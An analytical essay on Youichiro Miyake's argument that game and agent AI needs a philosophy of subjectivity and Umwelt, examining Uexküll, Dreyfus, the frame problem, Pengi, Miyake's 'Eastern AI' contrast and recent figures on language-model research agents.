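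This use of "Umwelt" is much narrower than Uexküll's. In *ユクスキュルから見た世界*, Masato Kato (加藤正人) retells Uexküll's example of an oak, which is useful timber to a woodcutter, a demon to a lost girl, shelter to a fox and food to a beetle. Seeing the oak as a demon is hardly a reflex. For Uexküll, the girl's Umwelt would include everything the oak means to her, so it would cover all of Miyake's layers.

Both slide decks also contain a loop between a body, *S*, and an object, *O*. The body acts on the object (*f*) and senses it (*p*). *R* stands for representation, which turns the body into an image of the body, *S*′, and the object into an image of the object, *O*′. The diagram then repeats the loop between the images:

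*S* → *f* → *O* → *p* → *S*

*S*′ → *f*′ → *O*′ → *p*′ → *S*′

Suppose a wolf pushes against a gate. The gate moves a little, and the wolf feels it give and ends up standing closer to it, so each has changed the other. One level up, the wolf has an image of a loose gate and an image of itself as able to shift it, and it can use these images to try out a harder push before making one. Further levels can represent these images in turn. Miyake concludes that the "self" is a sequence of selves and the "object" a sequence of objects. His Japanese word for the sequence, 序列, suggests a ranking, which fits a series of levels better than a series of moments.

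He illustrates the loop with a vehicle from the game *Halo 2*, marked with one arrow for the direction it will move and another for getting in. The arrows describe the vehicle only by what a body could do to it.

### A constructed example: one crate, two worlds

In a constructed example that doesn't come from Miyake, a guard and a wolf in a game enter the same yard, which contains a crate.

The guard can see 30 metres ahead, hear, and remember the usual layout of the yard, but he has no useful sense of smell. He can walk, crouch, open latches and push up to 60 kg. The wolf can smell things 50 metres away, hear, and see well enough to judge heights. It can run, follow a trail, scratch, and jump up to 1.5 metres. A fact enters a character's world if the character can both detect it and act on it.

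| Fact on the map | In the guard's world | In the wolf's world |
|---|---|---|
| The crate is solid and 1 metre high | Cover to crouch behind | Ledge to jump onto |
| It weighs 40 kg | Something to push against the gate | Nothing |
| The lid has a latch | Something to open | Nothing |
| There is meat inside | Nothing while the lid is shut | Food to scratch at |
| The player's scent is on one side | Nothing | Trail to follow |
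| It is 2 metres from its usual place | Reason to investigate | Nothing |

Four of the six facts matter to the guard and three to the wolf. Only the height matters to both, and it means something different to each. The wolf may need only a ledge, a smell of food and a trail that happen to be in one place, rather than a "crate".

The functional circle then exposes a bug in the wolf's behavior. The wolf smells meat and scratches, but the lid stays shut and the smell doesn't change, so the wolf scratches forever. The guard avoids this because when he sees that the crate has moved, he looks behind it and updates his memory of the yard, which ends the cue. The tick avoids it because landing gives her a new cue. To fix the wolf, the designer could let the lid break, or make the smell attract the wolf less after repeated failures.

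If a sore leg reduces the wolf's jump to 0.8 metres, the ledge becomes an obstacle, although the map and the species haven't changed. A list fixed in advance for wolves would be wrong here.

### Is that a subjective world or only a data table?

There is a good case for calling each character's world a data table, since the program stores all six facts and selects from them under rules that somebody else wrote. Feiten (2022), in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*, explains that for Uexküll an Umwelt is private, unique to each living subject, and accessible only through that subject's experience. The wolf in the program isn't alive, and its world isn't private, because a programmer can print out everything in it.

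But the tick's behavior would also fit in a table, with three rows. Uexküll knew that a physiologist could treat the tick as a machine running through three reflexes, and he replied that an animal has an operator as well as machinery. On Uexküll's view, the game wolf is disqualified because it lacks a subject for whom the cues mean something, not because it has few rules. Adding more rows wouldn't supply that subject.

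The case for a subjective world is stronger in the organising sense, because the wolf's world depends on what this wolf can sense and do, changes when its leg is injured, and explains why it ignores the latch. The wolf barely has a standpoint if its world is a list that the designer filters once and never updates, but it has more of one if it keeps revising that world through its own sensing and acting. Nakashima's view would go further and locate the Umwelt in that activity, so a printout would only record it. The wolf could have such a standpoint even if it never felt hungry.

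## Does an agent need such a theory, and how was the book received in Japan?

Miyake's case for bringing philosophy into game development comes down to an argument with four premises. The numbering and wording here are a reconstruction from the book's themes and his later slides:

1. An agent that acts by itself has to pick out the few things in its surroundings that bear on what it is doing.
2. A list of facts can't do this for it, because facts matter only from a point of view, and a point of view belongs to something with a body and aims.
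3. Whatever has a point of view has a world of its own, made up of what it can sense and act on.
4. Engineering supplies an agent's modules but doesn't explain what a point of view or a world is. Phenomenology and Uexküll's biology do.
5. Therefore, anyone who wants to build an agent needs a theory of subjectivity and world.

"Subjectivity" here only has to mean an organising point of view, since none of the premises refers to feeling. The word "needs" is more of a problem, because it could mean that nobody can build an agent without such a theory, or only that the theory helps people design lifelike characters.

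Much of what Miyake says fits the weak reading. One of his 2022 slides contrasts AI as an academic field, which adds functions one at a time, with the AI people dream of, such as the robot boy Astro Boy. He draws a thin bridge between the two and wants to thicken it so that each side can influence the other. On this view, philosophy helps developers work out what they are aiming at. But he also wants to build an inner life for an AI, and it is easy to move from that aim to the strong reading.

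### Agents built without the theory

The strong reading has a gap even if the first three premises are true. If every agent must have a point of view, it doesn't follow that its builder must have a theory of points of view. The tick's world of smell, hair and warmth evolved without a theory. A developer could also produce an agent with a point of view by trial and error, or by training it.

Miyake's own work counts against the strong reading too, since the companions in *Final Fantasy XV* run on standard industry techniques.

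Language-model agents are a harder case, because they do much more than a game companion. Developers train a large network to predict text, train it further on tasks, and let it read files, run programs and decide what to do next based on the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much such agents speed up the company's own research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of delegated tasks they completed without human intervention rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

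Some of that rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed. Success also depends heavily on the task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model for its users.

Still, nobody finishes a four-hour research task by considering every fact about it. An agent monitoring a training run has to pick out the one curve that looks wrong among many that look fine. This is the ability in premise 1, and developers produced it through training, without a philosophical account of relevance. The Rundown AI also describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, diagnosed a broken pipeline at the company, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

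Miyake could reply that performing tasks differs from living in a world of one's own. A researcher chose the task, and the agent is no worse off if the training run crashes, whereas a real wolf that misses its prey goes hungry. Some of OpenAI's findings seem to support him. Researchers there complained about the agents' judgement, and when they sampled the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with them. But they also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, so good judgement about research may not require having anything at stake.

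The reply is right about the difference, but it narrows the conclusion to the claim that an agent *with a world of its own* needs a theory behind it. In the organising sense, a language-model agent arguably has a limited world already, since files, messages and error reports exist for it and the noise of the server room doesn't. In the felt sense, no success rate could show whether an agent has a world. People would then need the theory to judge what they had built, which is a good reason to read Husserl, but on the strong reading they needed it to build anything at all.

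### Dreyfus and the frame problem

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus started from similar premises and concluded that AI would fail. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he used Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty to argue that people know what matters in a situation because they have bodies and needs and are already involved in it. He argued that a programmer can't write that involvement out as rules.

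Dreyfus was responding to very confident forecasts. An introduction to the philosophy of AI that Keisobiblio (2024) posted as a sample describes the predictions that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, made in 1958. They thought that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important theorem, and compose music that critics found beautiful, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. Ten years later, none of this was close to happening, and Dreyfus wrote that he expected hardly any further significant progress.

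Dreyfus was right about the ten years but wrong about the longer run. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. In October 2026, The Rundown AI notes, OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal proofs. Dreyfus had found a weakness in programs made of explicit rules, but he couldn't infer from it what other kinds of program could do.

Miyake draws a more useful conclusion from the same philosophy. If relevance depends on a body, a situation and needs, a developer can try to give a character all three, and a game is an easy place to do it. But the strong reading repeats Dreyfus's mistake of assuming that every agent has to find what matters the way people and animals do.

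The frame problem underlies this dispute. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised it in 1969 as a puzzle in logic. A program that reasons from stated facts needs statements of both what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. If a yard has 200 facts and a guard has 30 possible actions, this can take up to 200 × 30 = 6,000 statements, most of them as obvious as "opening the latch doesn't move the wall". Logicians later found more compact ways to write them. Philosophers are interested in the broader and harder problem of how a system can identify which facts are relevant without first examining them all.

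Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, illustrated this in 1984 with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot knows that the battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, but it pulls the wagon out because it hasn't worked out that the bomb will come too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. This robot is still deducing them when the bomb goes off, having just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it stays outside the room because it is occupied with ignoring thousands of irrelevant ones.

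In Japan, the AI researchers Hitoshi Matsubara and Koiti Hasida argued in 1989 that nothing with limited capacity can solve the frame problem completely. People don't solve it either, but they manage most of the time and occasionally overlook something important. A Japanese translation of McCarthy and Hayes's paper came out the following year with an essay by Matsubara, under the title *人工知能になぜ哲学が必要か* ("Why does artificial intelligence need philosophy?"). Miyake took up nearly the same question in his lectures a quarter of a century later.

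If Matsubara and Hasida are right, premise 2 is too strong, because a body and a point of view reduce the problem but don't remove it. The wolf in the yard saves time by never considering the latch on the crate, but it would also walk into a trap that the latch sets off.

Philosophers bring Heidegger into this debate more often than they do Husserl, but he isn't one of the five thinkers in Miyake's book. In his well-known example, a carpenter busy hammering attends to the job and hardly notices the hammer until it breaks. Shunsuke Kadowaki and Yukihiro Nobuhara edited a Japanese volume on Heidegger and cognitive science, *ハイデガーと認知科学*, in 2002. In robotics, Rodney Brooks at MIT built machines that responded directly to their surroundings instead of consulting a detailed internal map. Dreyfus approved of dropping the map, but objected that the robots reacted only to fixed features and that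 nothing became more or less important to them as their situation changed.

The Japanese philosopher Masahiro Morioka has surveyed this Heideggerian work alongside that of Hans Jonas, who thought an organism's surroundings matter to it because it must keep taking in material to stay alive. A related diagram in Miyake's 2022 slides puts physical metabolism next to "information metabolism", his term for thinking. But a game wolf stops processing information when someone switches it off, and unlike an animal that starves, it can later resume from the same point.

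### Does the theory make better characters?

A good example of the weak reading is Pengi, a program Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote in 1987, almost thirty years before the book. It plays an arcade game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. An ordinary program might record that bee 7 is at certain coordinates. Pengi instead keeps track of things like "the bee that is chasing me" and "the block I'm about to kick". One rule then covers whichever bee is chasing the penguin, and the program doesn't need a full list of bees.

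Agre was influenced by Heidegger, so philosophy did contribute to a working design in Pengi. Dreyfus objected that the penguin still followed a rule to kick a block when it was near enough, and that the program learned nothing from doing so. This is a fair objection to Pengi as a model of human skill, but it doesn't matter to a designer who only wants a penguin that dodges bees convincingly.

Uexküll's functional circle is useful in the same modest way. Applying it revealed that the wolf would scratch at a closed crate forever. Asking what a character can sense, what it can do, and what ends each cue takes almost no effort and catches mistakes before players encounter them.

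That does not yet show that philosophy makes characters more lifelike. A fair test would give two teams the same budget, have only one of them study Uexküll and Merleau-Ponty, and ask players to rate the characters without knowing which team made them. Without such a test, the case rests on examples, and many of the best tricks came from developers who were just trying to fix a bug. Lifelike characters also don't always improve a game. An enemy that runs away when it is losing may be more believable but less fun. The weak reading is plausible enough to make the method worth trying, but it hasn't been proven.

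### What readers made of the book

Signed Japanese reviews of the 2016 book are hard to find, so any account of its reception is tentative. Its Goodreads page has one four-star rating, with no written comment, and lists one person who wants to read it. This is weak evidence of opinion in Japan, where readers are more likely to use Bookmeter, Booklog or Amazon's Japanese site. Newspapers, journals or games magazines may well have reviewed the book in print.

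The warmest comments come from people with a reason to be favorable. In a notice advertising the next event, Shibuya Bunka says that the school "has inspired many participants". The introduction to Miyake's interview on The Ghost in the Shell website discusses the series as a whole and doesn't assess the first volume. Detailed praise is hard to find. Complaints that the book is too difficult or gets its philosophers wrong are also hard to find, but their absence doesn't mean readers found it easy or accurate.

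The sequels and invitations show that a publisher and an audience wanted more, but not that they agreed with the argument. A 2025 reading list suggests that Miyake's later work has its own audience. In *人工知能と哲学、惑星的思考、人間中心ではないデザイン……「生命、知能、惑星の人工化」を考えるための22冊*, desilo recommends 22 books for a symposium on artificial life and intelligence, including a 2024 volume that Miyake co-edited but not the 2016 book. The omission is weak evidence of how the 2016 book was received, because the list is short and its theme is broad.

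### From five Europeans to "Eastern AI"

The second series, on Eastern philosophy, had nights on the Daoist thinker Zhuangzi, the Japanese scholar of Islam Toshihiko Izutsu, Buddhism, Nāgārjuna and Zen. Out of this material came Miyake's contrast between "Western AI" and "Eastern AI". Miyake's 2022 slides set out the two sides in a long table, which includes these pairs:

| | Western AI | Eastern AI |
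|---|---|---|
| Structure | Combined parts, arranged horizontally | Chaos, with a vertical order |
| Method | Takes things apart | Lets things come into being |
| Starting point | A specific problem | The body |
| Relation to the world | Rebuilds it as information | Merges with it through the body |
| Language | Builds with words | Strips words away |

The body is on the Eastern side of the table, but in 2016 Miyake used two Europeans, Merleau-Ponty and Uexküll, to explain why an agent needs one. The contrast in effect revises the first book by turning a disagreement within European thought, between mechanism and the living body, into one between West and East. "Western AI" is a reasonable label for the engineering style that Miyake associates with Descartes, but it poorly describes the five philosophers he started with.

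The Eastern material helps with a problem the first book left unsolved. Buddhists try to free themselves from *bonnō*, the desires and attachments that make people suffer, whereas Miyake wants to give AI attachments. This comes closer to addressing Dreyfus's point about needs than a better sensor or a more detailed map would. A wolf attached to its den has a reason to treat a noise near the den differently from the same noise elsewhere. But if the attachment is only a number that a programmer typed in, the wolf gains a standpoint only in the organising sense.

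The Ghost in the Shell introduction, written in December 2023, goes further and refers to predictions that Western AI will reach an "inevitable impasse". OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October 2026, which doesn't look like an impasse, even allowing for the changed mix of tasks.

The third series moved from the inner life of one AI to a society of AIs. Its five nights covered whether people and AI can understand each other, what kind of society AI will build, whether AI will form a culture, whether people and AI can love each other, and what happiness would be for an AI. The last question makes little sense unless "subjectivity" includes felt experience, so the ambiguity in the first book's summary matters more here.

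According to desilo, the 2024 volume, *人工知能と哲学と四つの問い* ("Artificial intelligence, philosophy and four questions"), grew out of a series in the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence in which AI researchers talked with humanities scholars, mainly philosophers. Miyake edited it with Yoji Kiyota and Takako Ouchi. The four questions are what communication, consciousness, society and the real world are for an AI. The volume exposes Miyake's interests to specialists' objections more directly than the evening lectures did, but it isn't an independent judgement on the 2016 book.

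The school resumed in January 2026 with a new theme, "neurophilosophy". According to Shibuya Bunka's notice for the first night, Miyake would compare how neural networks and Yogācāra each began and changed their fields. Yogācāra is a Buddhist school that explains the world people experience as arising from consciousness.

That May, Miyake spoke to the Japanese government's study group on people and digital technology. His slides name none of the five European thinkers but include some of their ideas. He defines spatial reasoning as recognising a space by imagining how a body would move through it, which seems close to Merleau-Ponty's thinking. He also treats a whole city as an agent, with sensors, a body, an unconscious and a consciousness.

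The slides divide intelligence into three elements. The first is ability, such as reasoning and learning. The second is subjectivity (主体性) in the organising sense, which means entering deeply into the world and becoming the starting point of one's own actions. The third is autonomy, which includes being aware of oneself in the world. Miyake thinks fully autonomous AI doesn't exist yet and expects rapid progress on it in the 2030s.

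He also tells the group that most AI can't leave the "frame" it has been given, meaning the way someone has set up the problem. He says it solves only the problems people give it and can't even solve similar ones. The claim about similar problems was already out of date, because one language-model agent can handle many kinds of research task. The claim that people set the problems holds up better, since OpenAI's figures are for tasks that researchers chose to delegate. But the frames are getting looser. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic estimates Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, with a person supervising, and the broader the prompt, the more of the problem Claude has to define.
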